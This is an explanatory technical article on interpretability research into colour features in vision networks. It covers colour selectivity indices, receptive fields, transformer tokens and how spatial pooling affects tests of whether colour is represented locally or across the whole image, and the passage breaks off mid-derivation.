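# Testing whether vision networks represent colour locally or across the whole image

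## What it means for a colour feature to be localised or diffuse

Vision networks are artificial neural networks that take an image as input and compute something from it, such as a label or a caption. The layers between input and output produce intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers search a trained network's activations for numbers that track some property of the image, and colour is one of the simplest properties to look for. If a network receives a photograph of a red mug on a grey table, some of its activations will differ from those for the same photograph with a grey mug. Most vision networks keep a rough map of the image through many of their layers, so each difference has a location on that map. The differences may be where the mug is, almost everywhere including the bare table, or at a few places well away from the mug.

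Anyone interpreting a network's internal maps needs to know whether a colour feature is localised or diffuse. A heat map of a "red" response shows where the red objects are only if the response is localised to them. Researchers who want to remove the colour from the activations also need to know whether it is present at a few positions or at all of them.

### The grid of activations

A convolutional network builds its map with kernels, small arrays of weights that slide over the input. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with a 3×3 input containing the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order and a 2×2 kernel with 0 and 1 above 2 and 3. At the top-left position the sum is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, so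 the output is a 2×2 grid. *What is not where* (Kelleher and Dobnik, 2018) explains that, because the weights are the same at every position, each value in the output grid is a test for the same visual pattern in its own part of the image.

A layer has many kernels and so produces many grids. One such output channel is a unit, a cell of the grid is a position, and the values that the unit takes across all positions form its activation map. In the notation used from here on, $A_k(p)$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $p$. "Feature" is wider than "unit": it means anything in the activations that tracks a property of the image. If $h(p)$ is the list of all channel values at position $p$, the three usual kinds of feature are:

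- a unit, where $A_k(p)$ is simply the $k$-th number in $h(p)$;
- a direction in activation space, where $A_k(p) = w_k \cdot h(p)$ for some fixed list of weights $w_k$;
- a latent of a sparse autoencoder, where $A_k(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot (h(p) - b) + c_k)$, with $b$ and $c_k$ constants and ReLU an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. All three kinds give one number per position, so the same definitions apply.

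A position deep in the network depends on more of the image than the cell it stands for. Its receptive field is the part of the input that can influence its value. In the textbook example, a second 2×2 kernel on top of the first gives a single number that depends on all nine inputs. For a plain stack of $L$ layers with kernel widths $m_l$ and strides $s_l$ (the stride is how far the kernel moves between stops), Araujo and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width

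$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (m_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

Three layers of width-3 kernels with stride 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide. If the first two layers have stride 2 instead, it is 15 pixels wide. In deep networks the receptive field can be larger than the image, although the pixels near its centre usually have far more influence than those near its edge. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced the term effective receptive field for the smaller region whose influence is not negligible.

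The original vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), gets its grid by cutting the image into square patches and turning each one into a vector called a patch token. An image of 224×224 pixels with patches of 16×16 gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patch tokens. The network adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and it puts one extra token at the front, the class token, whose final state summarises the whole image. For a transformer, $p$ runs over the patches. The class token has no position in the image, so a feature that is active only on that token falls outside the definitions below.

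The layers of a transformer alternate between two operations. One transforms each token by itself. The other, self-attention, mixes tokens: position $p$ receives

$$o(p) = \sum_q a(p,q)\, v(q),$$

where $v(q)$ is a vector computed from token $q$, and the weights $a(p,q)$ are never negative and sum to one. The network works out these weights afresh for every image from the tokens themselves. The *Transformers* chapter of the computer vision textbook by Torralba, Isola and Freeman illustrates this with colour. Asked for the colour of an impala in a safari photograph, an attention layer could put a weight of one third on each of three impala patches, and the receiving token would then hold their average, a brownish colour. Nothing in the formula requires the receiving token to be near the impala. The chapter accordingly warns that tokens stand directly for image patches only at the input.

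### Localised, diffuse and displaced

The red mug from the earlier example covers four positions of a 5×5 grid. The leftmost grid marks those positions with R, and the other three grids are possible activation maps of a feature that responds to red.

```
image          localised      diffuse        displaced

. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0      5 4 5 5 4      0 0 0 0 0
. R R . .      0 8 9 0 0      4 5 5 4 5      0 0 0 0 0
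. R R . .      0 7 8 0 0      5 5 4 5 5      0 0 0 0 0
. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0      4 5 5 4 4      0 0 0 0 9
. . . . .      0 0 0 0 0      5 4 5 5 5      0 0 0 0 7
```

A colour feature is localised if it is active only at or next to the positions where the colour lies. Adjacent positions count because their receptive fields may cover part of the coloured object. A feature is diffuse if it is active at most positions in the image, wherever the colour lies. A feature is displaced if it is active at a few positions away from the colour.

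These definitions assume the feature is colour-selective, meaning that it responds more strongly when the colour is present than when the same image is grey or differently coloured. The diffuse grid alone does not show this, since a feature unaffected by colour could produce the same numbers. The definitions also need a cut-off for "active" that suits the feature's range. A cut-off of 6 would suit the localised map but leave no active positions in the diffuse one. Real features can fall between the types, for instance by responding strongly on the object and weakly everywhere else.

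One image is seldom enough to classify a feature, because the definitions depend on how its activity changes as the colour moves. If the mug moves to the right-hand edge, localised activity moves with it and diffuse activity stays spread over the grid. The displaced response might stay in its corner or shift somewhere else. It might also have been a response to something in the corner that changed with the mug, such as a faint red reflection.

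Terms vary in the literature. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) call a feature "non-localized" if its most active patches are scattered across the image, but also if they are away from the part of the image that causes the activity. One of their examples, a feature for despair rather than a colour, was most active on a patch of background floor, but the activity was caused by spilled pills elsewhere in the image.

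### Activity, evidence and readout

Where a feature is active can differ from where its evidence lies, meaning which pixels cause the activity. In the displaced grid, the feature is active in the lower right corner, but if painting the mug grey abolishes that activity, the evidence is on the mug. The two can also differ when the activity is perfectly localised. A unit that compares a surface with its surroundings could be active only on the mug and still depend on the grey of the table around it.

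Whether a colour feature is localised or diffuse also depends on its readout, meaning which positions the later layers use. A feature can be strongly active at a position without affecting the output. Conversely, many convolutional networks end by averaging each activation map over all positions, so they weight every position equally even when only four values in the map are nonzero.

| Question | Quantity | Tests that bear on it |
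|---|---|---|
| Activity: where is the feature active? | $A_k(p)$ at each position $p$ | Activation maps, position by position |
| Evidence: which part of the image drives it? | Change in $A_k(p)$ when image patch $q$ changes | Attribution to the input; recolouring one part of the image |
| Readout: which positions do later layers use? | Change in the output when $A_k(p)$ changes | Ablation at chosen positions; gradients of the output at each position |

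Attribution scores each part of the input, or of a layer, by its estimated contribution to a chosen output. Ablation sets a feature to zero, or to its average, to see what changes downstream. Two other common tests do not fit neatly into the table. A probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen activations, and a probe trained on a single position tests whether the colour can be recovered there. This is close to the question of activity, but a probe can succeed by combining many weak signals, and its success does not show that the network uses them. Grad-CAM produces a heat map by weighting each activation map by its average gradient and adding the maps up. Averaging the gradient removes information about which positions in a map affect the output most, so the shape of the heat map comes from activity, and readout affects only the single weight given to each map.

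Spatial pooling reduces a whole map to its mean or maximum, which by itself is not enough to answer any of the three questions. For example, the localised and displaced grids above both have a maximum of 9.

In a transformer, the attention weights of the class token may not show which patches the image summary is read from. Using them this way relies on what *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls the patch integration assumption, that the summary is a weighted average of the patch features and the weights show which patches it came from. This assumption can fail because a patch with a large weight contributes little if its vector $v(q)$ is small. Some transformers also have register tokens, extra tokens tied to no patch, and the summary may draw mainly on those. The class token also carries forward information from earlier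 layers, which the last layer's weights leave out. The paper's argument concerns image information in general, but a colour signal travels by the same routes.

### Why an image of a single colour cannot decide

Showing the network a plain field of red is a reasonable way to find out whether a feature responds to red, but it cannot show whether the response is local.

Let $r(p)$ be the redness of the image at position $p$, from 0 to 1, and consider two idealised features on a grid of $N$ positions:

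$$A_{\text{local}}(p) = r(p), \qquad A_{\text{diffuse}}(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q r(q).$$

At each position, the local feature gives the redness of that patch, while the diffuse feature gives the average redness of the whole image. On a plain red field, $r(p) = 1$ everywhere, so both maps consist entirely of ones, and a finer grid or more careful measurement would not distinguish them. With the mug, which covers 4 of 25 positions, the local feature gives 1 on the mug and 0 elsewhere, while the diffuse feature gives 0.16 at every position.

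Photographs dominated by one colour have most of the same problem. In a close-up of a tomato that fills 23 of the 25 positions, the local feature is 1 at those 23 and the diffuse feature is 0.92 at all 25. Both features count as active at the 23 positions, so they differ in where they are active only at the other two, at the edge of the picture. This matters in practice because a researcher who collects the images that activate a "red" feature most strongly is likely to get close-ups like this one.

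A real network's map for a flat field is rarely quite even, and the unevenness can also mislead. Convolutional networks often pad the image with a border of zeros, and Araujo and colleagues point out that receptive fields near the border include some of that padding. In a transformer, every patch of a flat field starts with the same content but a different position embedding. A bright rim or a gradient across the map may therefore reflect the network's geometry rather than where the colour is.

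Tests with flat fields can also miss colour features. D2L describes a kernel with weights 1 and −1, which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. The kernel responds at the boundary between a white and a black area and returns zero inside both. A unit that does the same with red and green does not respond to a plain red field, but it would respond along parts of the mug's outline.

Tracing the response back to the input would distinguish the two idealised features even on a flat field, since one depends on a single patch and the other on all 25. But this only shows where each feature's evidence comes from. Testing whether its activity is localised or diffuse requires an image with some red and a good deal that isn't red.

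### Why colour could go either way

For many visual properties the expected answer is fairly clear: an ear is in one place, and "indoors" is true of the whole picture. Colour belongs to both groups. The light that reaches a camera or an eye from a surface depends on the surface and on the lamp or sky above it. *Spectral Sharpening of Color Sensors* writes this as

$$C(\lambda) = R(\lambda)\,E(\lambda),$$

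where $\lambda$ is wavelength, $R$ is the share of light that the surface reflects and $E$ is the light that falls on it. White paper at sunset sends reddish light to the eye. Under the usual simplifying assumption $E$ is the same across the scene, while $R$ changes from one object to the next. So a feature that tracks $R$ has a reason to be localised, and one that tracks $E$ has a reason to be diffuse. The assumption is rough: as *The effect of illumination cues on color constancy in simultaneous identification* notes, illumination also differs between direct sun and shade, and a feature for the colour of the light might then cover half an image.

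A network may well need both localised and diffuse colour features. *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy* (2022) has networks name an object's surface colour under many different lights, with shifts in the light often larger than the difference between neighbouring surface colours. When the shift is that large, the object's pixels alone are not enough to identify its surface colour. A feature for surface colour could then be active only on the object while much of its evidence comes from the rest of the scene. Conversely, a network could estimate the colour of the light from a single bright surface and then represent it at every position.

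The architecture allows a colour feature to be localised, diffuse or displaced, but doesn't determine which. Stacked convolutions widen the area each position can draw on, and attention can carry colour information across the image in a single layer. But small kernels favour nearby pixels, and each transformer layer adds its result to the token it started from, so a patch token tends to keep some of its own content. That tendency has exceptions. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) proposes that large, sufficiently trained transformers learn to recognise patches with redundant content and use their tokens to store information about the whole image, losing local detail. The proposal is about image information in general, but if it also holds for colour, a patch of bare table is a likely place for a displaced response to the mug.

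## Finding the colour features to be tested

A feature can only count as localised, diffuse or displaced if it responds to colour. A single layer of a vision network may have hundreds or thousands of units, and most respond in much the same way to a photograph and to its grey copy. Researchers therefore first screen the units by scoring how much each one's response depends on colour. The choice of measure affects every later test, because some measures favour units with one strong local response and can miss units whose colour response is weak but widespread.

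### The colour selectivity index

The best-known measure comes from a group at the Computer Vision Center in Barcelona, who adapted it from the way physiologists describe the tuning of single brain cells. Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, set out the calculation. In outline:

1. Run a large set of colour images through the network and record the unit's activations.
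2. Keep the patches that excite the unit most, typically 100 of them. A patch here is the receptive field of the position that responded.
3. Turn the same images grey and record the unit's activations again.
4. Add up the colour activations $a_j$ and the grey activations $a'_j$, and compute

$$\mathrm{CSI} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j a'_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The published formula first divides every activation by the unit's highest activation in the dataset, but that constant cancels in the ratio.

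Suppose a unit's responses to its five best patches are 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 in colour, and 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 in grey. The sums are 40 and 12, so the index is 1 − 12/40 = 0.70. If the grey responses had been 10, 9, 7, 7 and 5, the index would be 1 − 38/40 = 0.05. By the usual cut-offs, a unit above 0.25 is highly colour-selective and a unit below 0.1 is nearly colour-blind. The upper cut-off is lenient, since a unit can pass it and still keep almost three quarters of its response when the colour is removed.

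Small positive values are weak evidence that a unit is selective for colour. The patches in the sum are the ones that excite the unit most, so almost any change to them, even a slight blur, will tend to lower the response. Converting a patch to grey can also remove more than colour. Where a red area meets a green one of equal brightness, the edge between them disappears, so a unit that detects edges of any kind will respond less.

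Units that respond to brightness could also be mistaken for colour units. *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* controls for this by showing a network artificial images of plain disks and squares at three levels of luminance and four levels of saturation, from grey to full red. It keeps only the units that respond more to red than to grey at every level, then takes the 5% with the largest average difference. A unit that responds only to how bright or dark a surface is would fail this test.

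Some evidence suggests that the index measures what it should. Self-supervised networks are often trained with colour jitter, which randomly changes the hue and saturation of images and so teaches the networks to ignore colour. In *Planckian Jitter*, Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022) compared this with a milder procedure that imitates only natural changes in the colour of the light. The networks trained with ordinary jitter had far fewer colour-selective units in their last layer. They were also worse at naming flowers, a task that depends on colour, with 30.00% accuracy on small images against 42.75% with the milder procedure.

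### Colour units from layer to layer

Early studies disagreed about where in a network the colour-selective units are, partly because they measured different things. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) examined VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers trained to recognise objects in 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. They calculated each unit's colour index without using grey images. They first averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated the unit most, giving more weight to those with higher activations. They then measured the angle between the main direction of colour variation in the averaged picture and the black-to-white axis. Patches of many different colours average to a greyish picture, which gives a small angle.

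They found colour-selective units at every depth, with the largest share, up to 40%, in the shallow layers. Removing colour from a set of ImageNet photographs raised the network's error rate from 27.50% to 51.12%. The angle measure can miss a unit excited by two opposite hues, such as orange and blue, because the hues can average to grey.

*Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017), a companion study, describes how the type of colour response changes with depth. Early layers contrast pairs of opposite colours. Beyond the first layer, other units respond to single hues and together cover the colour circle. In deeper layers, colour becomes tied to shape, and units respond to coloured parts of objects or to an object of one colour against surroundings of another.

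Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, used the whole activation map. They ran about 3,000 images from one dataset and 15,000 from another through VGG-19 and AlexNet, two networks trained on ImageNet, once in colour and once in grey. For each unit $k$ they averaged the map over all positions and took the mean difference:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\bar{A}_k(i) - \bar{A}_k(i')\right),$$

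where $M$ is the number of images, $i'$ is the grey copy of image $i$, and $\bar{A}_k$ is the spatial mean. A unit counted as colour-sensitive if $S_k$, ignoring its sign, exceeded twice the standard deviation of the scores in its layer.

In VGG-19, about 7.1% of the units in every layer passed. We can learn little about the network from this consistency, because the threshold rises and falls with the spread of scores in each layer. If a layer's scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 5% would pass whatever the layer did with colour. Average sensitivity, which is more informative, fell with depth, while units became more specific to particular classes of object.

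Engilberge and colleagues also showed the colour-sensitive units 100 plain images, each with a different hue. Most units had one or two preferred hues. Some did not respond to any of the plain images, presumably because they also needed shape or texture. One unit in the fourth block of VGG-19 responded to nearly every hue except one. Such a unit would be hard to find with the Barcelona index, because the patches that activate it most would lack the colour that suppresses it, so turning them grey might change its response very little.

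Colour sensitivity does not decline with depth on every measure. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) took the image patches that most strongly activated units in AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, divided each patch into segments by colour, and varied the hue and strength of colour in each segment. They found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer. Both results could be right, because a deep unit that responds only to red ladybirds doesn't respond to most images or at most positions. It therefore adds little to a layer's average sensitivity, but its response to the patches that activate it most may depend heavily on the red.

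### Single-opponent and double-opponent cells

The colour index does not measure how a unit combines colours across space. Physiologists had long measured colour and spatial tuning together in the visual system, where they distinguish two types of colour cell. A single-opponent cell is excited by one colour and inhibited by another, so a cell that prefers red to green responds to a plain red surface. A double-opponent cell has this preference in one part of its receptive field and the reverse preference in a neighbouring part, so it responds best to a boundary between the two colours.

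A simplified version shows the difference. Let $x(p)$ be redness minus greenness at position $p$, and let $p+1$ be the next position to the right:

$$A_{\text{single}}(p) = x(p), \qquad A_{\text{double}}(p) = x(p) - x(p+1).$$

The second formula applies the subtraction in D2L's edge kernel to colour. On a plain red field, where $x = 1$, the single-opponent response is therefore 1 and the double-opponent response is 0. Where red lies to the left of green, the double-opponent response at the boundary is 1 − (−1) = 2. For the red mug on a grey table, the single-opponent unit is active all over the mug, while the double-opponent unit is active only along the mug's right edge if a ReLU removes negative values. Both units have a colour selectivity index of 1 because $x$ is zero everywhere in a grey image. Their activation maps differ, but both are localised under the definitions used here.

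Harris, Mihai and Hare applied this classification to convolutional networks. They used striped patterns to test for spatial opponency and plain colours to test for colour opponency, and classed a unit as opponent if some stimuli raised its response above a baseline and others lowered it below that baseline. They compared networks of different depths, some of which had a bottleneck (an early layer with very few channels). Almost all units in the bottleneck layer were both spatially and colour-opponent, while those in the next layer became non-opponent. The architecture can therefore determine where in a network colour boundaries are the main signal. Flachot and Gegenfurtner studied standard networks and saw a more gradual change from single-opponent to double-opponent units with increasing depth.

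Opponency describes the pattern of evidence inside one receptive field. It leaves open how far activity spreads over the grid.

### Colour units in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions to match pictures with text, so a unit in the model might respond to the colour red, to the written word "red", or to both. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, looked for such units in a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, after finding that the model often names colours wrongly. When they showed it a colour word printed in a different colour on a white background, it gave the written word in 81.11% of cases and the colour of the print in 16.72%.

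The researchers first computed each unit's colour selectivity index from the 100 ImageNet patches that activated it most. Colour selectivity was slightly lower than in networks trained only to recognise objects, and the researchers suggest that learning to read may have turned some colour units into text units. The preferred hues of the remaining colour units closely followed the distribution of hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965.

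Next they ran 495,000 images of coloured words on coloured backgrounds through the encoder. For each unit they took the images that excited it most and calculated what share of the total activation came from images with a given colour label:

$$f_c = \frac{\sum_{j \in c} w_j}{\sum_{l} w_l},$$

where $w_j$ is the activation for image $j$. If a unit's activations sum to 50 and images with a red background supply 40, its share for a red background is 0.8. They used these shares to sort the units. Some responded to a colour in the print or the background, some to any word at all, and some to one colour word in any print. The units they call multimodal responded to a colour in all three forms: as print, as background and as a written word. A further group barely responded to these images.

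Units for actual colours were common in the lower layers, and the number of units for colour words increased with depth. The multimodal units appeared in shallower layers, which was unexpected because earlier work had found multimodal units for other concepts only in deep layers.

Multimodal units complicate a test of localisation because the word "red" printed in blue could activate them where nothing is red, making their maps look displaced. Test images without writing avoid this problem. Units that respond to either print or background need a separate test for each, because a high share for red does not show whether the response stays with the red area.

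### Checking that a unit really is about colour

A high colour index shows that a unit responds less when all the colour is removed from an image. The unit may also respond to other features, and later layers may not use its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites earlier findings, not specific to colour, that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts its importance to the task. For colour, Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues switched off units in the last convolutional block in four groups, from low to high colour index. Accuracy tended to fall most when they switched off the groups with higher indices. This suggests that the networks use colour-selective units, though results for a whole group do not show that any particular unit matters.

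*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for single units. It proposes three criteria that an interpretation has to meet at the same time: completeness, falsifiability and relevance. In their ordinary sense, these mean that the interpretation should account for the unit's behaviour as a whole, make predictions that could turn out wrong, and describe something that matters to the network. The protocol combines four kinds of evidence:

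- ablation, to find out what the unit contributes;
- synthetic images with controlled colours;
- sorting of natural images into categories;
- changes to the input image.

Five units met all three criteria. They came from ResNet50, a convolutional network, and from two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32. The units were selective for different parts of the spectrum. Their selectivity could be excitatory (a colour raises the response), inhibitory (a colour lowers it) or bimodal (the unit responds most to two colour ranges). Only the excitatory type is well suited to a search for the patches that activate a unit most strongly.

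Five validated units show that a single unit can support a tested claim about colour, but they cannot be used to estimate how many other colour-selective units would pass. The criteria of completeness, falsifiability and relevance also do not settle whether colour is represented locally or across the whole image, because a localised unit and a diffuse one could both meet them.

### What the best patch leaves out

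The Barcelona index contains an assumption about space. The group's software, CVC-Color's *nefesi*, defines a unit's top-scoring images as the receptive fields that gave its highest activations. In effect, it ranks each image by the unit's highest activation at any position, $\max_p A_k(p)$. A strong response at one position puts an image at the top of the list, but a slight increase at every position may not affect the ranking.

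Two invented units on a 5×5 grid show how much this can matter. Unit A responds strongly to the shape of the mug's handle, whether the image is in colour or grey. Red anywhere in the image also raises its response by 0.5 at all 25 positions. Unit B responds strongly to red at one position on the mug and has a constant response of 2 to the texture of everything else. For simplicity, the example uses one image instead of the usual 100.

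| | Unit A: weak colour response everywhere | Unit B: strong colour response in one place |
|---|---|---|
| Colour image | 8.5 at the handle, 0.5 at the other 24 positions | 9 on the mug, 2 at the other 24 positions |
| Grey image | 8 at the handle, 0 elsewhere | 1 on the mug, 2 elsewhere |
| Index at the best position | 1 − 8/8.5 = 0.06 | 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 |
| Index from the spatial mean | 1 − 0.32/0.82 = 0.61 | 1 − 1.96/2.28 = 0.14 |

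At the best position, unit A is barely selective for colour and unit B is highly selective. Using the spatial mean instead makes unit A highly selective and puts unit B below the 0.25 cut-off. The best-position measure does not always miss a diffuse colour signal. If unit A did not respond to the handle, its index would be 1 on both measures. The measure is most likely to miss a diffuse colour signal when the unit also has strong local responses to something else.

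Cropping can also cut out the colour that activates a feature. In a convolutional network, a patch as large as a unit's receptive field contains everything that could influence that unit. In VGG-M, these patches grow from 7 pixels across in the first layer to 139 in the fifth. In a transformer, any token can draw on the whole image, so a small crop around the most active token might show only bare table when red elsewhere in the image caused the activity. Turning that crop grey would remove none of the red. Turning the whole image grey and measuring the same token again solves this.

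Measures that use the whole image have the opposite bias. Engilberge and colleagues' score averages over every position, so a strong response in a small area has little effect on it. The score can also miss a unit that some colours excite and others inhibit, because positive and negative differences cancel across images. Work on features other than colour also uses whole-image averages. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranks 50,000 images by a unit's mean activation over all patches and keeps the top 20 for interpretation. An image with one very active patch and little activity elsewhere would rank low under this method.

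Bianco (2025), in *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, applied a colour index to the features that represent a whole image (the class token in a vision transformer). For each unit, Bianco took the 1,000 images of coloured handwritten digits that activated it most and divided the summed grey response by the summed colour response. Unlike in the Barcelona index, low values mean high selectivity. Bianco counted units below 0.25 as colour-selective, which corresponds to a Barcelona index above 0.75, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.25.

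By this standard, 7 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 (1.4%) were colour-selective. The average was about 26% for transformers trained with labels or hashtags and about 10% for DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. Another 326 units in ResNet-18 had ratios between 0.25 and 0.90. Some of these would probably count as highly selective under the Barcelona cut-off, so the percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

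Bianco's results also show why colour selectivity in the class token doesn't reliably predict selectivity in the patch tokens. The transformers trained with labels or hashtags had more colour-selective units than DINOv2 and were better at naming the colours of objects, but DINOv2 was better at marking skin in photographs, which uses the patch tokens. This is only indirect evidence about colour, because skin detection depends on more than colour and the two families of models differ in other ways. Even so, a unit that is colour-selective in the class token should be checked separately in the patch tokens before testing where it is active.

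For a study of localisation, it is safer to compute the index both at the best position and from the spatial mean, and to keep every unit that passes on either. The same method can be applied to a direction in activation space or a sparse-autoencoder latent. Finding units that a colour suppresses requires an additional search that compares images containing that colour with their grey copies.

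## What spatial pooling keeps and what it discards

Both colour indices at the end of the previous section rely on spatial pooling. One uses the maximum of the activation map and the other uses its mean. Researchers also often pool a layer before training a probe, because a 14×14 grid with 768 channels holds about 150,000 numbers and its pooled version only 768. Pooling discards the arrangement of the values, but comparing two kinds of pooling recovers part of the information each one loses.

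### The formulas

For a feature $k$ on a grid of $N$ positions, the common choices are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_k(p), \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_p A_k(p),$$

$$\text{generalised mean} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_k(p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \text{log-average-exp} = t\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_p e^{A_k(p)/t}\right).$$

The generalised mean requires values of zero or more. It equals the mean when $\gamma = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $\gamma$ grows. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore, 2021) shows that log-average-exp covers the same range, approaching the maximum as the temperature $t$ falls towards zero and the mean as $t$ becomes very large. Log-average-exp also accepts negative values, so it can be used for directions in activation space.

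A class token follows no fixed pooling rule. In the last attention layer of a transformer without registers, it receives

$$o_{\text{cls}} = \sum_p a(p)\,v(p) + a_{\text{cls}}\,v_{\text{cls}} + o_{\text{prev}},$$

where the $a$ are attention weights, $v_{\text{cls}}$ is the token's own value vector and $o_{\text{prev}}$ is its state from the layer before. Mean pooling ignores the order of the patches by construction. A class token has to learn to do so, as *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) points out.

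The patch term can also be a minor part of the sum. Lappe and Giese restricted the last attention layer of several DINOv2 models with registers to the patch tokens and compared the result with the normal output. The two matched almost perfectly in the two smaller models but poorly in the larger ones. For one image in the largest model, their cosine similarity was −0.0092, meaning they were nearly orthogonal. This is another reason not to infer colour in the patches from colour in the class token.

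### The same mean from two different maps

In a 14×14 grid, which has 196 positions, a localised feature might equal 5 at the 20 positions of a red object and 0 at the other 176. A diffuse feature might equal 0.51 everywhere.

| | Localised feature | Diffuse feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100/196 = 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Generalised mean, $\gamma = 3$ | 2.34 | 0.51 |
| Log-average-exp, $t = 1$ | 2.78 | 0.51 |
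| Maximum | 5 | 0.51 |
| Maximum divided by mean | 9.8 | 1 |

Mean pooling cannot distinguish a feature that is strongly active at a few positions from one that is weakly active at many if their means are equal, but the ratio of maximum to mean can. If a feature has the same positive value at $n$ of $N$ positions and is zero elsewhere, this ratio is $N/n$, so a feature active at 20 of 196 positions has a ratio of 9.8. The ratio measures how concentrated the activity is, regardless of its strength.

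The ratio measures how concentrated a feature is, not where it is. A displaced feature with a value of 5 at 20 positions of bare table also has a ratio of 9.8. The ratio also depends on the object's size, so a perfectly localised feature has a ratio of 1 if red fills the picture.

A constant background response lowers the ratio of maximum to mean. Adding 2 at every position of the localised map gives a maximum of 7 and a mean of 2.51, so the ratio drops to 2.8. Subtracting the grey copy's map removes this offset. The subtraction has to come before pooling if the maximum is used, but the order makes no difference for the mean. For example, unit B in the previous section had a value of 9 on the mug in colour and 1 in grey, with 2 everywhere else in both images. The largest change at any position is 8, but the two maxima differ by only 7 because the grey maximum lies off the mug.

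### Comparing probes on mean-pooled and max-pooled activations

A researcher can use the same contrast to test a whole layer. They run images with known colours through the frozen network, pool every channel once by its mean and once by its maximum, and train a separate linear probe on each set of vectors. They then compare the two probes' accuracy on new images.

Adding random variation to the example, independent at each position and with a standard deviation of 1, shows why the results can differ. Averaging over 196 positions reduces that standard deviation to 1/14, or about 0.07. Both features raise the mean by 0.51, about seven times as much, so a mean-pooled probe detects either easily. Without any red, the maximum of the 196 random values is about 2.7 and varies by about 0.4 from image to image. The localised feature raises the maximum to nearly 7, but the diffuse one raises it by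 only 0.51, not much more than its chance variation. If the localised feature were active at only one position, max pooling would have the advantage, because the mean would rise by just 0.03, too little to distinguish from chance variation, while the maximum would still usually stand out.

| Result | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum clearly better | A strong colour signal at few positions, on the colour or away from it | Variation shared by all positions, which averaging does not reduce |
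| Mean clearly better | A weak colour signal at many positions | Large coloured objects; a few extreme tokens that dominate the maxima; colour coded across several channels |
| Both good | Colour is readable after pooling | A strong localised feature or a strong diffuse one |
| Both poor | No linear colour signal survives either kind of pooling | Positive and negative responses that cancel in the mean, with other content setting the maxima |

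Max pooling can erase a strong, local colour difference when colour is coded across channels, because it takes each channel's highest value from whichever position has it. Suppose a red mug in one photograph gives 6 in one channel and 2 in another, a grey mug in a second photograph gives 4 and 4, and a bright window in both photographs gives 6 and 6. The maxima are 6 and 6 for both photographs, so the colour difference between the mugs is lost. Computing $w \cdot h(p)$, the value along the colour direction, at every position and then taking the maximum avoids this.

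The closest published comparison concerns image search and visual patterns in general. In *Local Features and Visual Words Emerge in Activations*, Siméoni, Avrithis and Chum (2019) connect max pooling's success in earlier retrieval experiments to sparse activations. They found that most values in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 were zero and that the active spots fell on the same building parts in different views. The generalised mean later did better than the maximum. Their explanation is that it lets more than one position contribute but is still more selective than the mean.

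A network's own pooling can also influence how far its features spread. During training, mean pooling sends an equal error signal to every position, while max pooling sends it only to the position with the highest activation. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) argue that mean pooling therefore encourages a network to find all of an object, and max pooling to find one distinctive part. They trained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, with each type of pooling. Classification error was similar, at 35.0% with the mean and 35.6% with the maximum. When the network also had to draw a box around the object, its error was 56.4% with the mean and 57.8% with the maximum. The effect is small and concerns object features, but different pooling layers could also confound a comparison of how two networks represent colour.

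Whichever probe performs best, its success is not evidence that the feature was diffuse. Shuffling the positions of a finished map before pooling changes none of the four quantities defined above, so a pooled probe receives the same input whether the 20 active positions form a mug or are scattered across the grid. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a toy example in which purely local evidence survives pooling. A small convolutional network with global max pooling learned to distinguish plus signs from circles near the centre of 16×16 images, then classified shapes near the corners with 100% accuracy. Likewise, finding colour in an image generator's latents after averaging them over the image is not evidence that the colour was represented diffusely.

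### Turning a pooled score back into a map

With mean pooling and a linear probe, the lost arrangement is recoverable as long as the researcher has kept the activations. Let $\bar h$ be the mean of the vectors $h(p)$, and let the probe have weights $w$ and a constant $b$. Then

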